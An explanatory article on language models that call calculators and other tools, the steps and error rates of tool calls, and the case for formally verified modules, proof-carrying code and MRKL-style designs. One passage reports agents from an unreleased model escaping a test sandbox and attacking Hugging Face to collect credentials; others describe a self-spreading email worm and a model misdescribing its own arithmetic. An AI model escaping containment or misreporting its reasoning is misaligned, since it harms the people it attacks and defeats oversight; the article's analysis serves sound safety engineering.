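# Language models that delegate to calculators and other tools, and the safety case for verifiable modules

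## How a language model hands a task to a tool

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a few digits. It responds to a multiplication problem as it does to any other prompt, by predicting which tokens are likely to come next. Commercial AI products now connect the model to ordinary programs, such as a calculator, a search engine or a database, which it can call in the middle of an answer. Engineers can specify and check some of these programs in ways that nobody can yet check a neural network, so some people argue that the combined systems are easier to trust.

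*The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) defines a compound AI system as one that "tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components". The components may be repeated calls to models, retrievers (programs that fetch documents) or external tools. An AI model, by contrast, is defined as just a statistical model, such as one that predicts the next token. The definition of a compound system is broad enough to include a method Google used to test its Gemini model, which samples 32 answers and returns the most common one if enough of them agree. It also includes AlphaGeometry, in which a language model suggests constructions for a geometry problem and a symbolic engine works out what follows from them. Of these two, only AlphaGeometry has a substantial component that works by explicit rules, which is the kind of component that matters for checking.

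Zaharia and colleagues give several reasons for building such systems. One is cost. In their made-up example, a model solves 30% of coding-contest problems, and tripling its training budget might raise that to 35%, while a system that samples many programs and tests each one might reach 80%. Another reason is control. They write that training influences a model but can hardly ever guarantee that it will avoid a given behaviour, whereas a developer can put a filter or a fact-check around the model.

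### One multiplication from start to finish

In July 2024, Wittmann asked two OpenAI models to multiply 6,574 by 9,132 without a tool (tutorial, *How to Turn GPT into a Calculator*, 2024). The correct product is 60,033,768. GPT-3.5 answered 60,088,968 and GPT-4o answered 60,052,968; on another try, GPT-4o gave 60,075,168. All three answers start with 600 and end in 68, as the correct product does, and are within 0.1% of it. According to Wittmann, a model has seen 3 × 7 = 21 often enough in training to recall it, but only estimates a product of four-digit numbers. Newer models have since replaced both of these, but the tutorial is still useful because it shows every message that passes between the model and the program.

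Wittmann then wrote a one-line Python function called `multiply` and sent GPT-4o a description of it along with the question: its name, the words "Multiplies a * b", and the two integers it takes. This time the model's reply contained no prose at all, only a structured request, which engineers call a tool call. Without its wrapping it looks like this:

```json
{
  "id": "call_1",
  "name": "multiply",
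  "arguments": { "a": 6574, "b": 9132 }
}
```

The whole exchange has six steps.

1. Decision. The model produces a request for a tool where it could have produced an answer. "Decides" is the usual word for this, though all that happens is that the tokens of a request come out ahead of the tokens of a reply.
2. Selection. The request names one of the tools on offer. Here there was only `multiply`; Wittmann later added functions for addition, subtraction and division.
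3. Arguments. The model fills in the values for the tool to work on, in this case two numbers from the question.
4. Execution. The program multiplies 6574 by 9132 and gets 60033768. No neural network takes part.
5. Return. The application adds the result to the conversation, under the same identifier as the call, and sends the conversation back to the model. The result is now in the model's context, the text from which it predicts its next tokens.
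6. Report. The model writes the answer for the user. These digits are predicted tokens again. The result in the context makes the right ones very likely, but nothing in the mechanism forces the model to copy them.

We can use these names to say where a wrong answer came from. Suppose the model had swapped two digits at the arguments step and written 6547. The calculator would have returned 59,787,204, which is correct for the numbers it received, and the user would have seen a wrong answer with no error message. A wrong result in the expected form, like this one, is called a silent error.

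Researchers classify failed tool calls in much the same way. Annotators for the benchmark *MCP-Atlas* (2026) use three classes: tool selection, tool input and interpretation errors. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on AI agent failures, describes a scheme with four: invocation, input specification, execution and output interpretation. The six steps here are a little finer. For example, *MCP-Atlas* counts failure to use a necessary tool as a selection error, while here it belongs to the decision step, separate from choosing the wrong tool.

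The steps help explain a failure in Wittmann's logs. He asked GPT-4o for (6573 × 9132) × 5423, which is 325,513,601,028. The model sent two calls at once, one for 6573 × 9132 and one for 9132 × 5423. The program executed both correctly, but the second call had the wrong arguments. It should have used the result of the first, but the model wrote both calls before that result existed. The model then made another error in the report step by giving the first product, 60,024,636, as the final answer, although neither product answered the question.

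In a successful run from the same tutorial, Wittmann instructed the model not to do even the simplest computation itself, then asked for (6573 + 1) × 9132. GPT-4o again sent both calls together, one to add 6573 and 1 and the other to multiply 6574 by 9132. The second call contained 6574 before the first had returned a result, so the model had done the sum itself and the call to `add` did not affect the answer. Its explanation to the user nevertheless described the addition as coming first and the multiplication second. The answer was correct, but only the multiplication had the reliability of a calculator.

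### Who runs the program, and who controls the sequence

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes tool use as a contract in which the model only writes requests, other software carries them out, and the results go back into the conversation. That software is usually the developer's own application, but for a few tools, including web search and code execution, Anthropic's servers do the work and send the developer a record of what ran. In both cases, the cycle repeats as long as the model's replies contain further requests, up to whatever limit the software sets.

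Ordinary code always processes the model's request before a tool is executed. Wittmann's application keeps a list of permitted functions and refuses calls to any others. Because of this separation, the model receives only a tool's description and results, never its code. If someone had attached the description "Multiplies a * b" to a function that adds, the model could detect the error only from implausible results.

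Developers can take over some of these steps from the model. According to OpenAI's guide *Function calling*, the model determines by default when to call tools and how many to call. A developer can instead force a call to one named function, so the model no longer chooses whether to call a tool or which one. A "strict" setting makes the arguments fit the declared form, so that `multiply` gets two integers rather than a word or a missing field. The setting doesn't check whether the values are correct, so it would accept 6547 in place of 6574. The guide also advises developers not to have the model fill in values the application already has. If a customer has just picked an order from a menu, the code can attach the order number to a refund request, so the model can't get it wrong.

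These settings are small cases of a larger design choice. Zaharia and colleagues ask whether the control logic, which determines what happens next, should be ordinary code that calls a model or a model that calls tools. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls code-driven systems workflows and model-driven systems agents. An arithmetic workflow might scan each question for an expression such as 6574 * 9132, send it to the calculator every time, and ask the model only to phrase the reply. Anyone who reads the code knows beforehand that the expression will reach the calculator. But the workflow would miss the same calculation if a user asked what 6,574 crates cost at 9,132 yen each. An agent can handle that question, but nobody can tell from its code whether it will call the calculator on a given occasion. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability matters,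 and agents for tasks where nobody can specify the steps in advance. It warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound.

Whichever design a developer picks, finding the faulty step afterwards depends on what the system logged. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, recommends recording the tool's name, the identifier of the call and, if the operation failed, the type of error. Developers have to switch on the recording of arguments and results, because these may contain sensitive information. This caution is reasonable, but under the default settings the correct multiplication and the one with swapped digits would leave the same trace, showing only that `multiply` ran without an error. To tell whether the model passed the wrong arguments or misreported the result, an investigator needs the tool's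 inputs and output and the model's final text.

### Tools that compute and tools that act

A calculator only returns a result, but other tools send emails, delete files or move money, and a mistaken call to one of those does damage before anyone has read the answer. In the survey *AI Agent Systems*, Xu (2026) places tool calls on a scale from read-only queries to irreversible operations such as payments, and argues that calls near the irreversible end should trigger extra checks or require a human's confirmation.

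In *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside programs. Stein sorted them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the model. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use. Stein measured use by downloads, so these figures show what people installed, not what their models went on to call. Even so, a calculator is no longer a typical tool, if it ever was, and conclusions drawn from it should be applied with care to a tool that can send a payment.

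The protocol has four labels for such differences, which a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with an open-ended set of outside parties. A tool with no labels counts as the worst case on all four. The labels are unenforced hints, and the post warns that a tool from an untrusted source can carry a read-only label and still delete files. For a guarantee, it recommends network controls or a sandbox, a sealed-off environment in which the program runs.

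A deterministic tool always gives the same output for the same input and state. `multiply` is deterministic, and so is a database query as long as the data don't change. Web search is not, because pages and rankings change between calls. A tool that contains a neural network, such as an image recogniser, has the same problem that delegation was meant to avoid, because its behaviour comes from training and nobody has a full statement of what it should do. Determinism is independent of harmlessness, since a command that erases a folder is predictable and a web search, which only reads data, is not.

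### Specification, testing, proof and the safety case

A specification is a precise statement of what a component must do for every permitted input. For `multiply`, it is enough to say that, given any two integers a and b, the function must return the integer a × b. The tutorial's code doesn't enforce the requirement for two integers. Wittmann's function gives b a default value of 1, and the description sent to the model marks only a as required. A call that leaves out the 9132 is therefore valid, and the program returns 6574 instead of an error. Division also needs a clause for a divisor of zero. Wittmann's version returns the sentence "Division by zero is not allowed" because the model has to receive something it can read.

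The Model Context Protocol's specification, *Tools* (2026), distinguishes two kinds of error message. One is for an unknown tool or a malformed request. The other is for a value that the tool rejects, such as a departure date in the past, and the application should pass this message on to the model so that it can try again. Both depend on somebody having specified what is unacceptable, so a number that is wrong but permissible triggers neither.

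Testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the right answers. A laptop could test `multiply` on all 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. But two 64-bit integers, the usual size inside a computer, can form 2<sup>128</sup> pairs, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, which is too many for any machine to test. Formal verification instead uses mathematical reasoning and proofs to verify that a system satisfies its specification, according to *formal verification*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST. A proof covers every possible behaviour, while tests cover a finite number of runs, as *Formal verification*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE, explains. The proof's guarantee holds only within the assumptions of the mathematical model, which for `multiply` would include the assumption that the Python interpreter and the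 processor work as their makers describe.

Checking a single output is sometimes easier than proving anything about the program that produced it. Schoolchildren used to check multiplications by casting out nines, which compares remainders after division by 9. The factors 6,574 and 9,132 leave 4 and 6, whose product, 24, leaves 6, so the right answer must also leave 6, as 60,033,768 does. The check catches the first two wrong answers in Wittmann's tutorial, which leave 0, but misses the third, 60,075,168, which leaves 6. A check like this tests only one consequence of the specification, so an answer can pass it and still violate the specification. A verifiable module is any component that has a specification and whose behaviour or output someone can check against it.

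A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a hospital wanted an assistant that multiplies a dose per kilogram by a patient's weight. A proof that the calculator multiplies correctly would be strong evidence about the execution step. The hospital would still need evidence that the model calls the calculator every time, passes it the right patient's weight and reports the product with the decimal point in the right place. Nobody can offer a comparable proof for those steps while a language model performs them, so the safety case would have to rely on testing, or on ordinary code that performs them instead.

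## The argument that checkable modules make AI systems safer

Some researchers think a partial proof, like the one for the hospital's calculator, is very valuable, and that engineers should build AI systems with as many provable parts as they can. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) argue for this in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, drawing on ordinary software engineering. They call a system specialised if it offers users a few well-specified services, however complicated it is inside, so a calculator is specialised but a general chatbot is not.

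Applied to a model that calls tools, their reasoning comes to this:

1. If a module has a specification, engineers can test it or prove it correct without examining the rest of the system.
2. A module with a known job needs only certain privileges, such as permission to read one file, and engineers can withhold the others.
3. The rest of the system reaches the module only through calls, which ordinary code can check and record.
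4. People therefore have to take less on trust than if a single neural network did the whole task.

The conclusion is only a comparison. It leaves open how much people still have to trust, and whether the remainder deserves it.

SHA-256, a function that turns a file into a 256-bit fingerprint, is a good example of a module that people have checked on its own. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say it is used in nearly all modern software because it is narrow. Since it does one thing, cryptographers could study it for decades, and everyone who uses it benefits from their work. Specifications also help catch mistakes before a program runs. In many programming languages, the programmer declares what kind of value each function takes and returns, and the compiler, which translates the code for the machine, rejects code that breaks the declaration. Learned systems rarely allow such checks. El-Mhamdi and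 colleagues suggest that this may be why people came to call their bugs "hallucinations".

The argument about privileges is separate and holds even for modules that nobody can specify. An AI model that only answers questions needs its input and some computing hardware, but not access to the internet, the file system, the webcam or the keyboard. If engineers withhold that access, a flaw or hidden backdoor can do only as much harm as the model's remaining privileges allow.

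Xu argues that a full trace ties each of an agent's decisions to the evidence and tool outputs behind it, so an investigator can audit and replay the run. Replay works especially well for deterministic tools. If the log holds the arguments, anyone can rerun `multiply` on them and check within a second whether the error came from the calculator.

### How a model adds without a calculator

Arithmetic works differently when a language model does it internally instead of using a calculator. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built an approximation of parts of the network that was easier to interpret, then tracked how internal features influenced one another on the way to the answer. The model used two parallel paths, one to estimate the size of the sum and the other to work out from the 6 and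 the 9 that the last digit had to be 5. It combined the two results to get 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. Nothing in the traced computation matched that description. The model may have learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and learned to do addition separately, by whatever means gave the right next token.

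Nobody specified how these two paths should work, so nobody can say in advance which numbers they will handle correctly. Wittmann's failed multiplications, with correct digits at both ends and wrong ones in the middle, look like what a similar pair of paths might produce, though the study traced a different model on a different operation. The model's own account of its method doesn't help find the fault either. With a calculator, an investigator can ignore that account and read the log. The tracing was also laborious, and the researchers estimated that it gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

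### Proof-carrying code

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful computers run only programs that can prove they are safe. This goes much further than pairing an unreliable model with a reliable calculator. The idea builds on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. The paper defines proof-carrying code as software that can produce, on demand, a formal proof that it meets certain specifications.

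Suppose a language model writes a new version of `multiply` for very large numbers. To multiply 6,574 by 9,132, the program splits the numbers into 65 and 74, and 91 and 32. It then does three smaller multiplications:

- 65 × 91 = 5,915
- 74 × 32 = 2,368
- (65 + 74) × (91 + 32) = 17,097

Next it calculates 17,097 − 5,915 − 2,368 = 8,814 and combines the results: 5,915 × 10,000 + 8,814 × 100 + 2,368 = 60,033,768. The school method would need four small multiplications, and on numbers with thousands of digits it takes much more work. But someone reading this code for the first time could reasonably doubt that it always works.

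With proof-carrying code, that person doesn't need to understand the trick. The model supplies the program and a formal proof that, for all integers a and b, the output equals a × b. The user's computer runs the program only if a proof checker confirms that the proof shows the program meets this specification. This guarantee doesn't depend on who wrote the code or why. If an attacker changed the program to give wrong answers, no valid proof of its correctness could exist.

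Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding one may take enormous effort. Checking is quick, and the checker can be short. Tegmark and Omohundro cite Metamath, a system for formal mathematics whose checker is 300 lines of Python. They conclude that people need to understand only the specification and the checker. An AI may write the code and the proof, but it must not write the checker.

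In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro regarded writing the code and proving it correct as the two hard steps. People had managed both for seL4, the core of an operating system, but only with "gargantuan effort". Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to take over much of this work, and in mathematics that has largely happened. Kang and Kim (2026) report in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* that OpenAI published more than 700 AI-generated manuscripts in October 2026, many with proofs written for the proof checker Lean. But Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to keep deciding what to prove.

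Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, because the insides of a language model are too messy to verify. In their plan, networks would discover knowledge and algorithms, and an AI would then rewrite these as ordinary code with proofs. A compound AI system, such as a chatbot that calls a calculator, still uses the network at run time, so proof-carrying code can cover the calculator but not the chatbot. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into code might have to be as capable as the systems they hope to control. As an alternative, they suggest giving the job to a second AI with full access to the trained network.

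The subtitle of their paper calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence. One of their arguments is that computers have finitely many states, so any safety property that has no proof can be violated. This is fair for proofs that exist in principle, but Kang and Kim point out that a machine with n bits of memory can have up to 2<sup>n</sup> states, and a real machine has billions of bits. A proof that goes through every state would be too long to write down, and a shorter one may be impossible to find. A system without a known proof may therefore still be safe.

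### What people still have to trust

Kang and Kim list four conditions that a safety proof depends on but doesn't establish. The checker must accept only valid proofs, and Lean's developers fixed several faults in 2026 that let invalid ones through. The mathematical theory behind the proof must be free of contradictions. The formal definitions must express what people meant. And the mathematical description of the system must cover everything the real system can do.

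For `multiply`, none of these is very worrying. Everyone agrees on what an integer is, and mathematicians have relied on the underlying theory for a century. The match with the real machine is the weakest point. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover.

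Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, propose a general scheme for safety guarantees that combines a safety specification, a verifier and a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A calculator doesn't need a world model, because its specification covers only inputs and outputs. The specification for a machine that injects a drug has to cover what happens to the patient, so someone must model how a body responds to a dose.

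Their verifier can offer less than an absolute proof. They rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ad hoc testing is level 1. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the developer can at least calculate how much of the space of possible behaviour the tests have not yet covered. They compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4%.

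The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, funded a programme along these lines called Safeguarded AI. In a November 2025 interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme's director described abandoning the selection process for one of its technical tracks. Another track, which had aimed to provide assurance for controlling physical systems, became a broader toolkit that also covers software, hardware and groups of AI agents. Since May 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has concentrated on verification tools and cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* justifies this focus on the grounds that an hour of work by AI agents can now produce more code than a human team once produced in months, while the ability to verify it has not kept pace. The change also shifts the programme towards computer systems, for which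 specifications are easier to write than for power grids or patients.

### How errors add up

Some arithmetic shows how much a perfect tool contributes. Suppose the steps of a tool call fail with probabilities e<sub>1</sub>, e<sub>2</sub> and so on. If the answer is right whenever every step succeeds, then

P(right answer) ≥ 1 − (e<sub>1</sub> + e<sub>2</sub> + …).

This holds no matter how the failures are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

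In an example with invented but moderate rates, the model fails to call the calculator when it should 0.5% of the time, passes wrong arguments 2% of the time and misreports the result 0.5% of the time. If the calculator never fails, these rates sum to 3%, so the answer is right at least 97% of the time. AI21 Labs measured argument errors in Jurassic-X, its calculator-using model, and found that they depend a good deal on how the model was trained.

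A 97% guarantee may be acceptable for a single question, but an agent that prepares a company's accounts might make 20 calls, each depending on the ones before. The 3% chances of error add up to 60%, so the guarantee falls to 40%. If failures in different calls are independent, the chance that all 20 go right is 0.97<sup>20</sup>, about 54%. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same formula for a world model that may be wrong at each step. If the error is at most ε per step, a guarantee proved over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>.

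Real failures are probably not independent. A model that misreads a column heading may pass the wrong number in all 20 calls. In the extreme case, the same 3% of runs contain all the failures, and 97% of runs are entirely correct, compared with 54% if failures were independent. But every call in a bad run is then wrong, so comparing one call with the next won't expose the mistake.

Better calculators can't improve any of these figures, because the calculator's term is already zero. Better arguments can:

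| Argument errors per call | Guarantee for one call | Guarantee for 20 calls | 20 calls, independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97% | 40% | 54% |
| 1% | 98% | 60% | 67% |
| 0%, because ordinary code supplies the values | 99% | 80% | 82% |

Even if every argument is correct, the guarantee for 20 calls cannot exceed 80%. A 95% guarantee would require a combined error rate of at most 0.25% per call.

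The hand-over also introduces errors. If a model gets small sums right 99% of the time without help, sending them to this calculator would raise its error rate from 1% to 3%. Delegation improves accuracy when the tool prevents more errors than the hand-over adds, as it clearly did for Wittmann's four-digit multiplications.

Checks can help where proofs can't. If the dosing tool rejects any weight above 300 kg, a misplaced decimal point produces an error message and the model can try again. Running a second calculator is less useful, because the calculator wasn't the problem. As Dalrymple and colleagues explain for redundant systems in general, two components that each fail independently once in a million runs will both fail only once in a million million. But if the same model chooses the arguments twice, its two attempts are unlikely to be independent.

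### Tasks that resist specification

The most obvious objection to the modular argument is that people mostly want AI for tasks that nobody can specify. El-Mhamdi and colleagues agree that drafting emails, translating and recommending content are such tasks, and they give two reasons. The first is that some specifications would be too long. They mention a conjecture that many tasks have no formal description shorter than a million lines of code, and note that the EU's AI Act takes up 144 pages without being anywhere near formal. The second is that people disagree about what some specifications should be, such as those for moderating hate speech.

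Substituting something measurable doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a developer can't define harmful advice and so forbids advice that contains certain words. The rule may work until a system optimises against it and gives harmful advice in other words. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this as Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate if a capable system optimises against it.

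El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that societies have dealt for centuries with questions whose answers can't be fully specified. No one can write down the correct punishment for every crime, but constitutions specify who may change the law and how. They call this specified governance, and they cite WeBuildAI, a system for distributing donated food. Its designers required that donors, recipients, volunteers and the charity all have voting power over who receives the food. Software can verify that the votes were counted as agreed. This supports legitimacy, but it guarantees only the procedure, and the food may still go to the wrong people.

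Another reply is to start with properties that are easy to specify. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, specifying that a computer must be impossible to enter without valid credentials doesn't require a formal definition of "don't harm humans". Dalrymple and colleagues give the further example of DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They also point out that other approaches to AI safety mostly share the difficulty, because they too need some formal statement of what a system should do. These are good reasons to do the work, but they don't make it easier to specify what a system should do in tasks like drafting emails.

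New kinds of certificate have the same limit. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that, besides the usual log entry and signature, an agent's important actions should come with a short cryptographic proof that they satisfied a formal rule. The paper states explicitly that such a proof would not show that the rule itself captures what is safe, lawful or ethical.

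Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, is more pessimistic. He accepts that a program that plays noughts and crosses can be fully verified from its source code, but argues that advanced AI can never be fully controlled and that there is no such thing as partial safety where human survival is at stake. This counts against promises of complete safety, which Tegmark and Omohundro come close to making. It is weaker against the more modest claim that adding a verified calculator to a system leaves less to take on trust.

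### Floridi's conjecture

Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, suspects that even with good specifications, no AI system can be both provably free of error and able to handle the full variety of the real world. If he is right, a pocket calculator can be infallible because it accepts only a narrow range of inputs, while a system that takes in photographs and prose and produces poems or computer code has to make mistakes.

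He gives this a mathematical form. The certainty C of a system is 1 minus its error probability on whichever input it handles worst. Its scope S is the Kolmogorov complexity of its inputs plus that of its outputs, where the Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The conjecture is that, for some constant k and every sufficiently expressive system,

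C × S ≤ k.

If this is true, perfect certainty (C = 1) is possible only for systems with a scope of k or less. Floridi offers no proof and says he expects an empirical regularity rather than a theorem.

The general idea is plausible, but the formula has problems. In a footnote, Floridi puts k below 1, whereas Kolmogorov complexity is a length in bits, and any real program is many bits long. A system with a scope of 1,000 bits would then have a certainty below 0.001, so it would be wrong more than 99.9% of the time on its worst input. Many verified programs do better. Floridi exempts trivial devices, but he also cites programs verified with the proof assistant Coq as examples of high certainty, and some of those are far from trivial.

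Kolmogorov complexity is also an odd measure of scope, because the set of all possible texts is infinite but has a very short description. A program that counts the letters in a text accepts the same inputs as a chatbot, and somebody could prove it correct for every one of them. People can define the right letter count exactly, but not the right reply to a message. This suggests that the obstacle to proving a chatbot correct is the specification, more than the range of inputs.

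Floridi recommends verified cores for critical functions, surrounded by learned components that handle messy inputs, and this advice doesn't depend on his formula. In a self-driving car, the brake controller would be verified, and a neural network would interpret the camera images. His conjecture offers a reason for this modular design but also implies a limit on what it can achieve. A chatbot with a calculator still accepts any question in any wording, so if Floridi is right, the combined system can't have the calculator's certainty.

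The main theorem of *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) is that no fixed formal system can certify every valid behaviour once the behaviours become complex enough. The paper suggests having each output carry its own proof, as in proof-carrying code, instead of looking for one set of rules that covers them all. A sound checker will refuse a safe action it can't certify, so the theorem threatens the usefulness of such a system more than its safety.

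### Safe parts in an unsafe whole

Another objection is that proofs about parts don't add up to a proof about the whole. Suppose a company lets an AI assistant make payments through a tool that limits spending to €500 a day. As Kang and Kim describe, a proof that such a limit holds usually relies on an invariant, a property that is true at the start, stays true after every step and rules out the bad outcome. Here the invariant is that the day's total is at most €500. The total starts at zero, and the tool rejects any payment that would raise it above €500. The limit therefore holds whatever payments the model requests, even if an attacker has taken control of the model.

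Suppose the company then opens an account at a second bank and adds a second tool with the same €500 daily limit. Both proofs are still valid, but the assistant can now spend €1,000 a day. If the company meant to limit total spending to €500 a day, neither tool's specification included that requirement.

Interactions with a language model are harder to foresee. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a module with few privileges can still be dangerous if other modules act on its output without checking it. For example, if an email program automatically sends a model's replies, an attacker can spread a worm by writing a message that makes the model produce more such messages. This can happen even though the model only writes text and the email program works as designed.

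One reply is to write the specification for the whole system. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that engineers can define what it means for a self-driving car to drive safely, even though nobody can formally define correct object recognition. They would then split the proof into obligations for the separate components. Some components, such as the neural network that interprets the camera images, have no specification of their own, but they describe techniques that automatically infer a contract for each component, stating what the other components may rely on. The company with two banks has a simpler remedy, which is to put a single gate in front of both payment tools and have it keep one total.

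### Tools that act on the world

Tools that run code or open network connections also increase the harm a model can do. In July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment, and about 700 of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and collected credentials. They escaped through a software package registry. The tests were designed as if the registry could only fetch packages, but it could also send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim argue that even a valid proof based on that assumption would not have prevented the escape.

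A verified calculator reduces what people have to trust, but a tool with internet access may increase it by more than any number of calculators can offset. The modular argument still holds, but it depends mostly on its premise about privileges, because what a tool can access matters more than whether someone has proved it correct.

Kang and Kim add that the limits of testing favour the attacker, who needs only one success, while no number of failed attacks establishes that a system is safe. They show that a better attacker or tester, even a very capable AI, finds existing flaws sooner but doesn't remove this asymmetry. They advise engineers to design a system around a proof of its safety from the start, since not every finished system that is safe will have one.

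Some researchers now try to guarantee safety at the interface between a model and its tools, without relying on the model itself. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) places a shield there that restricts which actions the model may take. The method uses logs of past tool behavior to calculate an upper limit on the probability that the system will reach an unsafe state within a set number of steps. The limit holds, with a stated level of confidence, for every model that operates behind the shield, so a company can replace its model without repeating the calculation.

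This approach suits the modular argument well because it requires no trust in the model, but it does require the developers to know the tools. They must specify beforehand which states are unsafe, and the calculation assumes that every possible outcome of an action lies within a known set. If a tool can produce an outcome outside that set, the certificate doesn't cover it.

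## How Jurassic-X learned to pass the right numbers to a calculator

In May 2022, AI21 Labs published *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022), an early full design for a language model with a calculator attached. MRKL stands for Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language and is pronounced "miracle". The company built a version called Jurassic-X. Language models of the time couldn't look up the day's exchange rates or a company's clients, and they were bad at arithmetic. Training a model further on one task tended to make it worse at others, so AI21 left its large model unchanged and connected it to specialized modules.

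A MRKL system has a set of modules and a router. Some modules are neural networks, including the large general-purpose model. Others are ordinary programs, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database query. The router, a specialised neural network, sends each question to the most suitable module. That module's output goes either to the user or to another module. In current systems the general model usually writes its own tool calls, whereas in Jurassic-X the router decided whether to call a tool, chose which one and supplied the arguments.

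If no specialist fits, the router sends the question to the general model, which Karpas and colleagues call a "safe fallback". It is safe in that the user always gets an answer, but it is less safe for arithmetic. If the router fails to recognise a sum, the question goes to the general model instead of the calculator, and the user gets a guess that looks like a calculated result.

Karpas and colleagues also claim that the design makes answers easier to explain, since the system can justify 1 + 1 = 2 "because the calculator said so". This is a better explanation than the one Claude 3.5 Haiku gave for 36 + 59, because the calculator did produce the answer. But it covers only the execution step, and would be just as true if the router had passed the calculator the wrong number.

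### Why the arguments are the hard part

The router can pass a question unchanged to another neural network, but a calculator accepts only numbers and an operation, which the router has to extract from the text. That is easy for "3-1=?", and Google's search box could already handle "How much is three minus 1". But people also write "a dozen" for 12, or "I lost one ball", which readers recognize as subtraction only if they know what losing something means. Google began to fail on such questions. Karpas and colleagues add that schoolchildren find word problems harder than bare sums, and that people sometimes disagree about which calculation a text describes.

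"MRKL Systems" concludes that handing arithmetic to a calculator requires work to train the router to extract arguments reliably, but that the amount of work is often manageable. Its experiments test only whether the model passes on the right numbers and the right operation, and it leaves the question of when to call the calculator for later.

Karpas and colleagues used J1-large, a model with 7 billion parameters, and left all of them unchanged. They trained it with prompt tuning, which places a few extra tokens (10 in this case) in front of every question and adjusts only the numbers that represent those tokens. The questions came from templates such as "How much is {x} plus {y}?". A program can fill in a template with any numbers and produce the correct expression along with each question. No expression in the test set had appeared in training, even in a different wording.

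The calculator did all the arithmetic and never made a mistake, so every wrong answer meant that the model had passed it a wrong number or operation. This makes the experiments unusually easy to interpret. When a model does its own arithmetic, a wrong answer may come from misreading the question or from miscalculating, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. Correct answers are slightly less conclusive, because a wrong call sometimes gives the right answer by luck, as 2 × 2 does in place of 2 + 2.

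### Forty sums

In the first experiment, the model trained on only 40 additions of one-digit numbers. It then correctly answered every test problem, which included the other 41 one-digit additions and 50 additions for each length from two to nine digits. In the same experiment with multiplication, its only score below 100% was 98% on six-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3, which had no calculator but was given solved examples of the same length in its prompt, scored 100% on two-digit additions, 80.4% on three digits, 25.5% on four and 9.3% on five.

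GPT-3 had to add the numbers, while J1-large only had to copy them, and copying nine digits isn't much harder than copying one. This is the simplest argument for delegation, since 40 examples were enough to teach J1-large a skill that worked at every length tested.

Even with a perfect score on 441 additions, the model could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The accounting agent in the previous section's example needed a combined error rate of at most 0.25% per call to have at least a 95% chance of completing 20 calls without an error. To show a rate that low, a developer would need about 1,200 test questions without an error, and the questions would have to resemble the ones users ask.

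### Words, phrasings and two-step questions

A model trained on numerals got only 15.6% of the questions right when the numbers were spelled out, while a model trained on number words scored 98.7% on numerals. Karpas and colleagues point out that the two forms reach the model as different tokens. The asymmetry probably arises because numerals can be copied straight from the question, so a model trained only on numerals never has to learn that "twenty seven" is 27. If the model passes the wrong numbers in a valid sum, the calculator returns a wrong answer without any error message.

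In 2022, solved examples in the prompt weren't enough to make a general language model use a calculator reliably. Karpas and colleagues tried giving the model 10 such examples instead of training it. This worked perfectly for additions written in numerals. For additions written in words, accuracy fell from 100% at two digits to 38% at six and zero at nine, while the prompt-tuned model never scored below 95%.

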